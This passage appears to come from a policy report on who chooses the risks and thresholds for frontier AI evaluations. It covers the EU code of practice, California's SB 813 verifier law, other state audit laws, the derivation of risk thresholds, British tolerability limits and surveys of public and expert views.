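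Other evidence counts against the idea that the drafters simply copied what companies wanted. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own framework in April 2025, during the drafting, but the drafters kept manipulation on the mandatory list. They also required outside evaluations in many cases, although participants complained that there were too few mature evaluators. The chairs' later appeal to the Commission suggests that they believed in the narrow reading. That belief and industry pressure could easily both have favored a narrower list.

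The compulsory list was shorter after more than 1,100 written submissions, but it still included weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. This is limited evidence against the worry that participation weakens tests of the most dangerous capabilities. A legal definition restricted what participants could add, and thirteen experts decided what to do with their comments, so it is hard to infer from the result which risks the participants would have chosen themselves.

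### What the final text requires for other risks

The final text of July 2025 no longer lists rights harms for "potential consideration". A developer must follow a set process for risks beyond the four compulsory ones, but decides the outcome itself.

The developer first compiles a list of risks that could stem from the model and be systemic, under five headings: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Samwald and colleagues give examples that developers "will draw upon", including risks to non-discrimination, privacy, the environment, public mental health and democratic processes, as well as risks from concentration of power and child sexual abuse material. The developer must also consider incidents involving its own and similar models, and relevant information from the AI Office or its scientific panel.

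The developer then analyses the nature and sources of each risk on its list and identifies which are systemic. Under the code, a systemic risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale through the products and services built on the model. The developer also considers other characteristics, such as whether the harm grows with the number of users or is hard to reverse. The risks it identifies as systemic go through the same analysis and evaluation as the compulsory four.

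The code leaves developers room to reach different conclusions about emotional dependence on a chatbot. It includes "public mental health" among its examples, so a developer should consider the harm. One developer might conclude that the risk is not specific to advanced capabilities, because people became attached to much simpler companion apps. Another might conclude that a model which remembers months of conversation and adapts to each user creates a risk that those apps did not. The code would allow the first developer to stop there but require the second to evaluate the risk, though both could have followed the process in good faith.

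The final text is still firmer than the March draft, under which developers would weigh the optional risks only "as appropriate". It also adds capabilities that could cause "persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights" to the possible sources of systemic risk. The letters from the negotiators and civil society came before these changes and may have influenced them. But the critics had asked for discrimination to return to the compulsory list, and it did not.

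People outside the company have a small part in the process. Under the March draft, developers could weigh the views of groups likely to be affected when they chose additional risks. The draft also suggested gathering evidence through surveys and community consultations, but required neither. In the final text's introductory recitals, signatories recognise the importance of engaging "expert or lay representatives of civil society" to understand a model's effects, but the step in which developers identify risks includes no instruction to consult anyone.

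The requirements for evaluators also favour professional knowledge. Samwald and colleagues list indicative qualifications such as a PhD or equivalent experience, a published evaluation method, or three years' work in a relevant field. These make sense for evaluating biological weapons risks. But if a developer chose to evaluate discrimination against disabled people, contributors like those who shaped DisaBench would not obviously qualify through their experience of disability alone.

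Outsiders may have more influence through the AI Office, because developers must take account of relevant information that the Office sends them or publishes. A civil society group with evidence that frontier models discriminate in new ways or on a new scale could ask the Office to share it with developers, instead of trying to persuade each one separately.

### What developers have assessed since

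The clearest change since July 2025 concerns manipulation. Google added a threshold for it ten weeks after the Commission published the code, though perhaps for its own reasons. OpenAI had dropped manipulation and brought it back only in the document it wrote for regulators. This suggests that the code prompted OpenAI to restore it, even though the code's list of mandatory risks is shorter than in the first draft.

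The main frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google still contain no threshold for discrimination. The companies may have assessed it in a separate document, as OpenAI did with manipulation.

The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models in August 2026, so a developer's decision to leave out a risk can now have legal consequences. Signatories must give the AI Office unredacted access to their frameworks and report to it on how they assessed each model, so the AI Office can ask a developer why it decided that discrimination was not a systemic risk. The code doesn't give the public a right to see the unredacted documents.

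## State-designated verifiers who choose their own metrics

The European code lists four risks that every signatory must assess, but California's SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, lists none. It creates auditors called independent verification organisations (IVOs), which the state designates as expert in assessing AI risks and identifying the metrics to use. Each applicant proposes its own metrics, and California's Government Operations Agency decides whether to designate it.

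The law adds to SB 53, California's 2025 transparency act, under which the largest developers write and publish their own safety frameworks. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, says SB 53 relies on companies to design their safety practices while government bodies verify their claims. The report concludes that California needs to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem".

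### What the law requires

The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the agency, by 1 January 2028, to decide what applicants have to submit, write criteria for judging them, and set procedures for suspending or removing a verifier. Applicants must describe their qualifications and the "benchmarks, technologies, metrics, and methodologies" they propose to use. The agency must at least consider whether an applicant can assess risks, has enough technical expertise, manages its conflicts of interest and is independent of the companies it assesses.

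The law sets a deadline for the agency's rules but no date for the first designation. A verifier sends its first annual report no sooner than 12 months after designation, so if the agency issues its rules at the deadline, legislators will not receive a report before 2029.

Developers do not have to use a verifier or undergo an audit to build or operate AI in California. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

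The law is unclear about what a verifier's work covers. It defines an AI auditor as someone who carries out "covered" audits, which examine the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. An IVO is an AI auditor with recognised expertise in risk, but another clause lets an organisation register as one without auditing compliance. One verifier might therefore check a developer's controls against existing statutes, a target chosen by the legislature, while another might test whether a chatbot fosters dependence, a target the verifier chose itself. The agency will have to make clear which kind of work it is endorsing when it designates a verifier.

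### Who advises the agency

The agency must convene working groups, including AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, to advise on standards, procedures and criteria. It consults consumer, labour and civil society organisations "as appropriate", along with universities, auditors, standards bodies and AI companies.

The membership rule sets only a minimum, so the agency could invite a trade union or a patients' group to join, but it could probably also finish its criteria without consulting either.

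Including engineers from rival companies makes it harder for one firm to write criteria that suit its own products. It does less to counter interests that the rivals share, such as keeping assessments cheap or leaving out a harm that all their chatbots cause. The safety experts may object to weak tests, but many of them will come from a small field, and critics already question how close that field is to developers.

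The working groups may also influence court cases. Their work includes the "identification of standards", and an audit carries weight in a lawsuit if it followed an identified standard. The law doesn't specify who makes the final decision to identify a standard, or how. The agency must report the groups' findings to the legislature, so people left out of the discussion should at least be able to learn the outcome.

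### How the bill changed

SB 813 began as a bill about how long occupational therapists must keep their records, according to the official digests collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). In March 2025 its author, Senator Jerry McNerney, replaced the text with a plan for AI. The plan changed repeatedly after that, and each main version let someone different choose the targets.

| Version | Who approves verifiers | Who chooses the targets | What a developer gains |
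|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Attorney General | The bill names some risks, and the verifier's plan settles the rest | A defence against injury claims |
| January 2026 | A state commission | The verifier, in a plan it submits to the commission | No legal protection |
| June 2026 | A state agency, using a commission's criteria | The commission, through published standards | Recognition for exceeding the legal minimum |
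| September 2026 | Government Operations Agency | The applicant, subject to the agency's criteria | An audit that courts treat as relevant |

The March 2025 version called the verifiers "multistakeholder regulatory organizations". The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025), an analysis for legislators, lists the risks that every verifier's plan had to address: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; malign persuasion; and models that act autonomously or escape the developer's control. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own list in spring 2025. The Attorney General could refuse a plan but not modify it, so legislators would have chosen which risks to cover, while private organisations chose the definitions, tests and pass marks.

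In return, certification would have given companies a defence against claims for injury or property damage, except where they had acted intentionally. The committee gave the example of a firm that noticed serious faults in certified self-driving software but put the cars on the road anyway. If a car killed a pedestrian, the family could not have held the firm or the developer liable. McNerney agreed to replace the defence with a weaker presumption that the developer had taken due care, which a plaintiff could rebut. The January 2026 version removed this presumption as well.

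The June 2026 version would have given outsiders the most power. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) describes a seven-member commission with one seat for civil society and one for workers. The commission would have written the standards that verifiers applied, including "advanced" standards that considered whom a system affects and how likely and severe the harms were. After the advocacy group Encode objected that the governor appointed too many members, McNerney agreed to let legislative leaders fill those two seats. The two members could not have carried a decision on their own, but they would have had votes, which outsiders who are only consulted do not have.

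The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough to judge standards for medicine, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. The committee suggested more staff, or working groups to advise the commission. Amendments on 24 August removed the commission and its standards from McNerney's bill. The working groups remained, but the bill no longer reserved places for civil society or workers. The Chamber's objection applies equally to the agency, whose officials may now have to judge one applicant's biology benchmark and another's child safety test.

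### Shopping for a lenient verifier

The company being assessed may pay its verifier at reasonable market rates, but the verifier may not accept terms that make any payment, or its size, depend on the result. This rules out a bonus for a good report, but it does not stop a developer from choosing its verifier or switching to another the following year.

Suppose a verifier charges $1 million a year, and a developer is 90 per cent likely to rehire it after a favourable report and 40 per cent likely after an unfavourable one. The verifier's expected income from that developer the next year is then $500,000 higher if its report is favourable, even though no contract links the fee to the result.

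Developers can also shop for a verifier whose metrics suit their product. A company whose chatbot encourages emotional dependence could hire a verifier that tests only for help with cyberattacks, then truthfully advertise that a state-designated organisation had assessed the chatbot. Or it could look for a verifier that tests for dependence but sets an easy pass mark.

A developer can shop for a pass even if every verifier is honest. Suppose a model should fail, but each verifier has a 20 per cent chance of passing it by mistake. If the developer hires four verifiers whose mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one passes the model is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59 per cent. The chance is lower if the verifiers tend to make the same mistakes. SB 813 doesn't require anyone to publish the results of an assessment, so the developer could announce the pass and keep quiet about the other reports,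 unless the agency's rules prevent it.

The Senate Judiciary Committee warned in 2025 that verifiers competing for business would have an incentive to lower their standards. Under the bill it was reviewing, a certificate would have blocked most injury claims, so a lenient verifier could have saved a company large sums in damages. The final law makes leniency less valuable, because a plaintiff can argue in court that the audit was weak.

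Several provisions also limit shopping:

- The agency sees every applicant's metrics and can refuse to designate it.
- Verifiers must summarise their methods each year and report changes to their funding, governance or application.
- The agency's suspension procedures must cover conflicts of interest, misrepresentation, failure to follow appropriate standards, and conduct that casts doubt on a verifier's integrity or competence.
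- A verifier that redacts a report must describe and justify the redaction as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years.

These provisions are better at catching a dishonest verifier than one that openly uses narrow tests. The annual report need not include how many models a verifier assessed or how many did badly, whereas the 2025 bill required information about certifications. That bill also let the Attorney General remove a verifier if a model it had certified caused significant harm or if its methods had become obsolete, but the final list of grounds includes neither. The payment rule also doesn't mention free access, such as the roughly $400,000 in credits that OpenAI gave METR to investigate OpenAI's own agents (Stan, 2026, *California is deciding who may verify AI*).

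The agency could close some of these gaps, because the law sets only a minimum for its criteria. It could require every verifier to test for a common set of harms and to disclose each assessment it begins. But the agency would then be choosing what to measure, with advice from groups in which only company engineers and safety experts are guaranteed seats.

Competition could also widen coverage. Universities and non-profits can apply, so an organisation of disabled people with enough technical staff could seek designation and offer a benchmark like DisaBench. It would then own the evaluation, in Delgado and colleagues' sense. But developers could still hire another verifier, so one that specialised in finding embarrassing harms might have few customers.

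### Positions on the bill

Fathom, a non-profit that advocates AI policy, sponsored the bill throughout. In 2025 it told the Senate Judiciary Committee that probably only a handful of organisations, including itself, had the expertise to become verifiers. Under the version it was then promoting, Fathom could have proposed its own tests and issued certificates that protected companies in court. Expertise in verification is useful for designing such a law, but Fathom also stood to benefit from it. The final law omits the legal protection but still allows Fathom to apply to become a verifier.

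The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group, still opposed the bill after the August amendments, though it welcomed the commission's removal. In its letter of 25 August, it complains that California is designating verifiers before deciding which uses of AI need checking or what an audit should evaluate. It also points out that the bill has no meaningful test of whether an applicant's metrics are technically sound and doesn't require independent validation of the applicant's methods.

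The alliance's alternatives would not necessarily give outsiders more say. It prefers international standards, which come from committees where companies already have great influence, and impact assessments that companies carry out themselves. It fears that companies will feel pressure to buy audits as protection against lawsuits, so it wanted the law to state that the lack of an audit could not by itself establish fault. The law meets only part of that request, ruling out liability "solely" for failing to comply with a standard.

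OpenAI, which the alliance lists as a member, endorsed the bill 15 days after the alliance's letter. The Senate had already passed the final text by 37 votes to none, so the endorsement came too late to shape it. Lehane (2026) explains in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that OpenAI would prefer federal assessments but thinks California can help set the rules until Congress acts. OpenAI had been more cautious about the states' role in July, when Lehane (2026) argued in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that federal experts should handle "highly technical reviews". The two positions are compatible if private verifiers do the technical work, but the state still has to judge whether those verifiers are competent.

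The Assembly committee's July analysis does not list Anthropic as a registered supporter or opponent. Anthropic's own proposal, from June 2026, would set the testing targets in law by requiring qualified third parties to test models above a set level of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. A developer could not avoid testing for one of these risks by hiring a verifier that ignored it. However, the proposal would not require companies to test for manipulation, discrimination or emotional dependence.

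Anthropic also suggested government or pooled funding for evaluators, which would weaken their incentive to please a client. Despite Anthropic's support for outside testing, some safety advocates said in October 2026 that its leaked federal bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and the company promised to revise it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

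### Auditor registries and compulsory audits

Newsom signed a companion bill, AB 1405, on the same day. It creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). The registry governs who may audit, but in the 2025 version of the bill, other state laws and regulations determined when a company needed an audit and what the audit covered.

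Under that arrangement, the legislature sets the scope of audits, and each new target requires another bill. SB 1119, which it passed in 2026, would require independent audits of companion chatbots, along with safeguards against harmful content for children and teenagers. Auditors checking compliance with those rules would have to examine child safety, a target that none of the three main company frameworks contains.

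Illinois went further in July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed a law that requires annual audits of major frontier AI developers. California had considered a similar rule for SB 53 and dropped it. According to the Assembly committee, the Illinois bill applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must write, publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risks, and hire an independent auditor to check whether they have complied with the law. The auditor can see all the material it reasonably needs. State officials can obtain the full report, while the public gets a summary from the developer.

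The Illinois bill limits audits to catastrophic risk, and the developer fills in much of the detail through its framework. An auditor could report that a company had skipped a biology test it had promised to run, but would have no broken promise to report on emotional dependence if the framework never mentioned it. The auditor has some freedom over methods, because the bill refers to "generally accepted auditing standards" and AI has few such standards. Illinois guarantees an audit of commitments that the developer largely wrote. A California verifier can assess a harm the developer never considered, but only if the developer agrees to hire the verifier.

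A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would combine parts of both approaches. Large developers would have to retain a federally licensed verifier to assess whether their frameworks were adequate and whether they had followed them. The verifier could therefore object that a company's list of risks was too short. A Massachusetts proposal would have evaluators assess catastrophic risks every four months. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that Anthropic disagrees with Google and OpenAI about the proposal.

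Virginia approved its own framework for independent verification organisations in April 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence; framework for person/entity acting as an independent verification org* (2026), although McNerney's office calls SB 813 the first such AI safety law in the country. Ohio has a similar proposal. TechNet, an industry group that opposed SB 813, argues that companies could face conflicting definitions of good practice in different states. These differences could also let a weak verifier that fails one state's criteria win approval in another.

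## Who sets the threshold for too much risk

A verifier that chooses its own metric still has to decide which results are bad enough to matter. Developers usually set a capability threshold, which does not specify how much harm they are willing to accept. To specify that, they need a risk threshold, a stated limit on how likely and how severe a harm may be before it counts as unacceptable.

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung of GovAI give an example of a risk threshold: the chance that cybercriminals use an AI system to cause a certain amount of damage must not rise by more than a certain number of percentage points. They found that developers mostly considered whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm, rather than how likely that harm was. They propose that companies set a risk threshold first and use it to help set the capability threshold.

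### From a limit on harm to a limit on ability

Once someone has set the risk threshold, analysts build a risk model, which traces the steps from a capability to the harm. They then look for the capability level at which the estimated risk would exceed the threshold.

To take invented figures, suppose a regulator decides that a new model may add no more than 25 expected deaths a year through one kind of attack. Analysts estimate that 50 groups attempt the attack each year, that each has a 0.1 per cent chance of success without the model, and that a successful attack kills 1,000 people on average. The sum is:

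extra deaths a year = attempts × (chance of success with the model − chance without it) × deaths per success

The analysts also need a test that tracks the chance of success. In this case, the test measures the share of relevant laboratory tasks that novices can complete with the model's help.

| Tasks completed with the model's help | Chance of success per attempt | Extra deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
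| 20% | 0.11% | 5 |
| 40% | 0.13% | 15 |
| 60% | 0.15% | 25 |
| 80% | 0.30% | 100 |

The capability threshold is 60 per cent, because a model at that level uses up the whole allowance. A developer could still release a model at 80 per cent if its safeguards stopped four in five groups from getting the model's help, because that would cut the extra deaths from 100 to 20.

The answer depends heavily on estimates that are hard to check. If only 10 groups attempt the attack each year, even the model at 80 per cent adds 20 deaths and stays below the limit. If 500 groups attempt it, the model at 20 per cent adds 50 deaths and exceeds the limit.

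Other parts of the calculation are choices about values. The regulator set the limit at 25 deaths a year, but could have picked 2 or 250. It counted deaths but not injuries, economic damage or fear. It also applied the limit to each model separately, so ten models at the limit could together add 250 deaths a year.

The choice of baseline also matters. Koessler and colleagues point out that a company could compare its model with a world without AI or with one where rivals already offer similar models. If each company includes its rivals' expected models in the baseline, each can call its own contribution small, and all of them can behave recklessly. Measuring risk over twelve months would suit a company's yearly planning, but it would leave out harm from a biological weapon that a group might need several years to develop.

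The method's main attraction is that it makes these choices visible. It also lets a company compare different dangers in the same units. Without it, a company might tolerate far more risk from hacking than from weapons without noticing. And if a company states its limit in advance, it will find it harder to decide after a worrying result that the risk was acceptable.

A company could still make the risk estimate itself look better than it should. To make this harder, Koessler and colleagues suggest having a different assessor estimate each step in the chain of events leading to harm, so that nobody can adjust the overall estimate to get the answer they want. They also note that companies know what their models can do, while governments have the intelligence about who might attack and how, so neither can estimate every step alone. For now, they recommend that companies use risk thresholds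 to inform decisions but not to determine them, and rely mainly on capability thresholds.

### The cost of being wrong

Even a perfect estimate of the probability would not show whether to release the model. Suppose a delay costs C, whether or not the model turns out to be dangerous, and releasing a dangerous model costs L. If the probability of harm is p, releasing the model has an expected cost of p × L. Delay is the cheaper choice when p × L is greater than C, or in other words when:

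p > C / L

If the harm would be 100 times as bad as the delay, the developer should delay once the probability of harm passes 1 per cent. If it would be 1,000 times as bad, the threshold is 0.1 per cent. Two people who agree that the probability is 0.5 per cent can therefore reach opposite decisions if they weigh the harm against the delay differently.

The rule assumes that a delay would prevent the harm and that a harm twice as large is exactly twice as bad. Some regulators reject the second assumption. Koessler and colleagues cite the Dutch nuclear industry, where the limit is 1 in 100,000 a year for an accident that kills 10 people and 1 in 10 million for one that kills 100. The limit is 100 times as strict for ten times the deaths.

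Philosophers of science have argued for decades about whether scientists should make such judgements. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists cannot avoid them. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, Rudner said we should demand much more evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. By the same reasoning, an evaluator who reports that a model "does not significantly help" with weapons has made a judgement about how bad a mistake would be.

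Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists could simply report the probability and let others decide what to do. An evaluator could likewise report a 0.5 per cent chance of harm and leave the cut-off to a regulator. Rudner had anticipated this answer. He would say that the evaluator must first accept that the evidence supports the 0.5 per cent figure before settling on it.

Heather Douglas strengthened the case in 2000 by looking at earlier stages of research. In studies of whether the chemical dioxin causes cancer, pathologists who examined the same rat liver slides disagreed about which showed tumours. Counting the doubtful slides as tumours makes a false alarm more likely, while leaving them out increases the chance of missing a real danger. AI testers face the same choice when a model produces a partly correct plan. By the time a regulator sees the probability, someone has already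 decided how to count those plans. Testers could return some of that decision to the regulator by publishing the result under both a strict and a lenient count.

The burden of proof has a similar effect. In August 2026 OpenAI acted on Astra's hacking skills because it could not rule out that they were critical. A rule that required proof might have let the company wait, even with the same test results.

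### Limits in other fields

Britain has set numerical limits on industrial risks for decades. The process began in 1986, when Sir Frank Layfield, who had led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national safety regulator, publish guidelines on tolerable risk. He said that public opinion should underlie the evaluation of risk. Many experts thought the numbers were too uncertain and too difficult for most people, according to HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988). HSE published them anyway because it believed such judgements are "not matters for experts alone" but for the people who bear the risks.

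HSE uses "tolerable" for a risk that people will live with in return for benefits, provided that someone keeps it under control and reduces it where possible. That is weaker than "acceptable", which means people are content to leave the risk much as it is. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) extended the approach beyond nuclear power and gives these limits:

| Risk | Limit per year | What it marks |
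|---|---|---|
| Death of a worker | 1 in 1,000 | Intolerable above this, with rare exceptions |
| Death of a member of the public who has the risk imposed on them | 1 in 10,000 | Intolerable above this |
| Death of a worker or member of the public | 1 in 1 million | Broadly acceptable below this |
| An accident that kills 50 or more people at one major industrial site | 1 in 5,000 | Intolerable above this |

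If a risk falls between the upper and lower limits, a company must keep reducing it until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

HSE treats the figures as guidelines and says that the upper limits for individuals "rarely bite", because most industries do much better. Public concern often matters more than the average risk. In the late 1990s the yearly risk of dying from a gas accident was about 1 in 1.5 million, below the level HSE calls broadly acceptable. HSE still took action, partly because some landlords were skipping cheap safety checks and putting their tenants, often young people, at greater risk than the national average.

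The public's role in setting these limits was mostly consultation. HSE invited and published comments on the 1988 document, and a second public inquiry, into a power station at Hinkley Point, examined the document closely. HSE then revised it in 1992. HSE received more than 150 responses to a draft of the 2001 document and describes the main changes it made as clarifications. The limit for accidents that kill 50 people was more political in origin. It draws on the risk from a group of industrial plants at Canvey Island, on the Thames. Parliament discussed that risk, and ministers judged it just tolerable after improvements. Elected politicians had therefore publicly accepted a particular risk before officials turned it into a general rule.

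These limits do not transfer easily to AI. In the invented example, the model at 80 per cent adds 100 expected deaths a year. Spread across 8 billion people, that is a yearly risk of 1 in 80 million each, far below the level HSE calls broadly acceptable. But those deaths come from one extra attack every ten years, on average, that kills 1,000 people. That is 500 times as often as HSE would tolerate an accident that kills 50 or more people at a single site. HSE designed the second limit for industrial sites, so it does not settle what to allow for AI. But the comparison shows that a developer could pass or fail the same model by choosing which kind of limit to apply.

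Regulators set very different risk limits, even for similar harms. Koessler and colleagues cite a review of limits for events that could kill 1,000 people. British safety authorities treated a yearly chance above 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable for transporting dangerous substances. The Swiss environment office set the limit for tunnels and fixed installations at 1 in a billion, which is 100,000 times as strict.

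Risk limits borrowed from other fields become too small to test when they are applied to the worst harms. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* starts from British rules on nuclear waste, which cap the risk of killing about five people at 1 in a million a year. Scaled to the whole human population, that limit becomes 1 in 1,000 trillion a year, and the paper argues for one far lower still. No evaluation of an AI model could show that a risk was that small. A regulator that applied the figure literally would have to ban every model that could conceivably pose the danger, so anyone who rejects a ban has to defend a less strict limit than the one for nuclear waste.

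### Asking people how safe is safe enough

A regulator could also base its limit on how much risk the public accepts. In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to infer this from people's behaviour, assuming that society had found a good balance of risks and benefits by trial and error. *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, reports his conclusion that people accept about 1,000 times as much risk from something they choose, such as skiing, as from something imposed on them with the same benefit. Most people cannot choose whether an AI model makes an attack on them more likely, so Starr's result would support a strict limit.

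Behaviour is a doubtful guide, though, because people may put up with a danger they dislike if they have no way to change it. *How safe is safe enough?* (Fischhoff, Slovic, Lichtenstein et al., 1978) reports a study that asked people directly. In it, 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, judged 30 activities and technologies. They generally thought current risks were too high, which is hard to reconcile with Starr's assumption that society had already found the right balance. They would accept more risk from activities with greater benefits.

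Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the study with a more varied group of 83 Americans recruited online in 2013. Participants who found an activity too risky said how many times safer it would have to be, and those who thought it could be riskier said by how much. Before answering, some participants had rated the activities' risks and the others had rated their benefits, a part of the design that is useful for anyone who wants to poll people about AI.

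| Activity | Times safer it should be, after rating risks | Times safer it should be, after rating benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Motor vehicles | 7.9 | 4.7 |
| Large construction | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| Nuclear power | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| Mountain climbing | 2.3 | 3.6 |
| Handguns | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Commercial aviation | 0.7 | 0.8 |

A figure below 1 means that, on average, participants would have accepted more risk than they thought there was. Those who had just thought about benefits asked for much smaller safety improvements in cars, but larger ones in mountain climbing. With only about 40 people in each group, chance could explain some of these gaps. The averages may also hide deep disagreement. Participants gave handguns the highest risk score of all 30 items, yet on average saw almost no need to make them safer, perhaps because some wanted far less risk and others would have accepted more.

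Answers of this kind are ratios, and a regulator can turn "five times safer" into a limit only if it knows the present risk. Regulators know the risk from cars because police record road deaths, but they don't know the risk of an AI-assisted attack that has never happened.

People also mean more by "risk" than deaths. Slovic and colleagues found that experts' ratings closely follow the number of deaths a year. Laypeople can estimate those deaths fairly well, but their ratings also reflect whether a danger could cause a catastrophe or threaten future generations. A limit based on expected deaths would leave out some of what laypeople object to. Cole and Withey (1981), in *Perspectives on Risk Perceptions*, doubted that researchers could identify a "socially acceptable" threshold at all.

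### Public attitudes to AI risk

Americans are worried about AI. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in September that 73 per cent were concerned that AI could threaten human survival and that 86 per cent supported independent safety standards for AI companies. That month, The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported a poll in which about two-thirds saw a moderate risk of that outcome. But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development, not stop it.

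These results measure concern, and people who are concerned about a risk may still accept it for a benefit. Many people want AI to slow down but continue, which suggests they would accept some risk but doesn't show how much. Concern also differs from how likely people think a risk is. In an earlier YouGov poll about human extinction from any cause, younger and older Americans differed more in how concerned they were than in how likely they thought extinction was. Among adults under 30, 62 per cent were at least somewhat concerned, compared with 29 per cent of those aged 65 and over.

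Surveys that ask for numbers mostly ask how likely a catastrophe is, and the answers vary widely. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that audience members surveyed before a Harvard event put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, at 50.5 per cent on average. When Grace and colleagues put a similar question to AI researchers in 2023, the median answer was 5 per cent and the mean 16.2 per cent.

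The Harvard audience had chosen to attend, which probably explains much of the difference. But the Harvard survey also had people pick from ranges, whereas the researchers had typed in a number, and it added a qualification about AI advancing "unimpeded". AI had also improved considerably in the more than two years between the surveys.

Wording can matter even within one survey. When Grace and colleagues asked some researchers about extinction or loss of power caused by human failure to control AI, the median answer was 10 per cent. That was higher than the median for the broader question, even though the broader outcome includes this one and so must be at least as likely. The form of the answer also affects the general public's responses. When researchers offered Americans a choice of phrases, an estimated 66 per cent said that extinction from AI was "not at all likely". When the same team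 later asked for a percentage, the average was 26, though the answers were so skewed that few people can have thought the risk was about that high.

A poll that asked people to set a risk limit would face all these problems and some of its own. People would need to know how severe the harm was, over what period, who would bear it and what they would gain in return. A fair test would describe the benefits first to some groups and the risks first to others, and offer different answer scales. If the answers differed tenfold between groups, a regulator could still learn whether people wanted a limit closer to 1 in 100 or 1 in a million, but it could not defend a precise figure as the public's choice.

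### What the OECD's consultation found

In 2024 the OECD held a public consultation on thresholds for advanced AI, along with a survey of experts. It asked the public to suggest useful publications, give views on different types of threshold and propose ways that governments or companies could set them, but it did not ask how much risk people would accept.

The consultation was open for about two months, but only 45 people took part. They had to write free-text answers to six questions, some about computing-power thresholds, which would have put off most people without a background in AI policy. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports that 12 participants stressed expert assessment and eight stressed public consultation. One objected that "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability" of harm.

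The expert survey had 166 participants from government, business, universities and civil society, out of 379 people invited. They rated 98 statements, and the researchers scored their responses from −2 for strong disagreement to +2 for strong agreement.

| Who should set thresholds | Average score |
|---|---|
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Governments and AI companies | −0.03 |
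| Panels that also include civil society, academia and affected people | +1.08 |

Experts broadly supported outside input, rating it 1.43 from academic and research institutions, 1.28 from civil society organisations, 1.12 from AI companies, 1.04 from the people most affected and 0.66 from the public. Some warned that the public often lacks the technical knowledge to contribute. That lack is a good reason to doubt the public's estimate of p in the formula above, but a much weaker reason to ignore its view of how bad L would be.

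The experts modestly supported deriving capability thresholds from risk thresholds (0.54). Private-sector respondents were close to neutral (−0.08), while everyone else averaged 0.70. Companies may see the weakness of risk estimates more clearly than others do, or they may prefer not to state how much harm they accept. Either explanation would fit the scores. As a group, the experts strongly agreed that companies might play down risks to stay under a limit (1.44) and that reliable ways to estimate risk were lacking (1.23). They split evenly (0.00) on whether to treat a risk threshold as a strict rule.

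Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that the survey included no question about whether thresholds were a good idea, which may have implied that they were. Schuett also co-wrote the proposal to derive one kind of threshold from the other.

### What the rules specify, and who could decide

Governments have so far promised limits more often than they have set them. The OECD's *Thresholds for Frontier AI* records that, around the Seoul summit in May 2024, 27 countries and the EU agreed to aim to identify thresholds for the risks of frontier AI. Sixteen companies promised at the summit to set out when severe risks would be "deemed intolerable", but under the agreed wording they could define that point in terms of capabilities.

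*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores one developer 7 per cent on setting a risk tolerance, because readers could only infer the tolerance from the company's capability thresholds. It recommends that developers state the maximum risk they will accept for each kind of danger, ideally as a probability and an amount of harm.

Laws leave the same gap. The EU's AI Act requires the remaining risk from a high-risk system to be "acceptable" without giving a figure, and the European code lets developers define their own levels of systemic risk, mainly by capability. California's SB 53 comes closer by defining a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. HSE's limit for industrial sites also starts at 50 deaths, but it sets a maximum frequency too. SB 53 requires only that the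 risk be "foreseeable and material", so each developer has to decide how small a chance it can disregard.

Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators are the most legitimate actors to set risk thresholds, because the harm would fall on people outside the company while the company gains from the release. The experts in the OECD's survey firmly rejected leaving the decision to companies, but they did not want governments to make it alone.

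The strongest objection to a precise limit is that the risk estimates are too poor to support one. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99 per cent, with the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who considers it effectively zero. Yampolskiy's estimate is above a limit of either 1 per cent or 0.1 per cent, and LeCun's is below both. A regulator would have to choose whose estimate to compare with the limit, and that choice could matter more than the limit itself.

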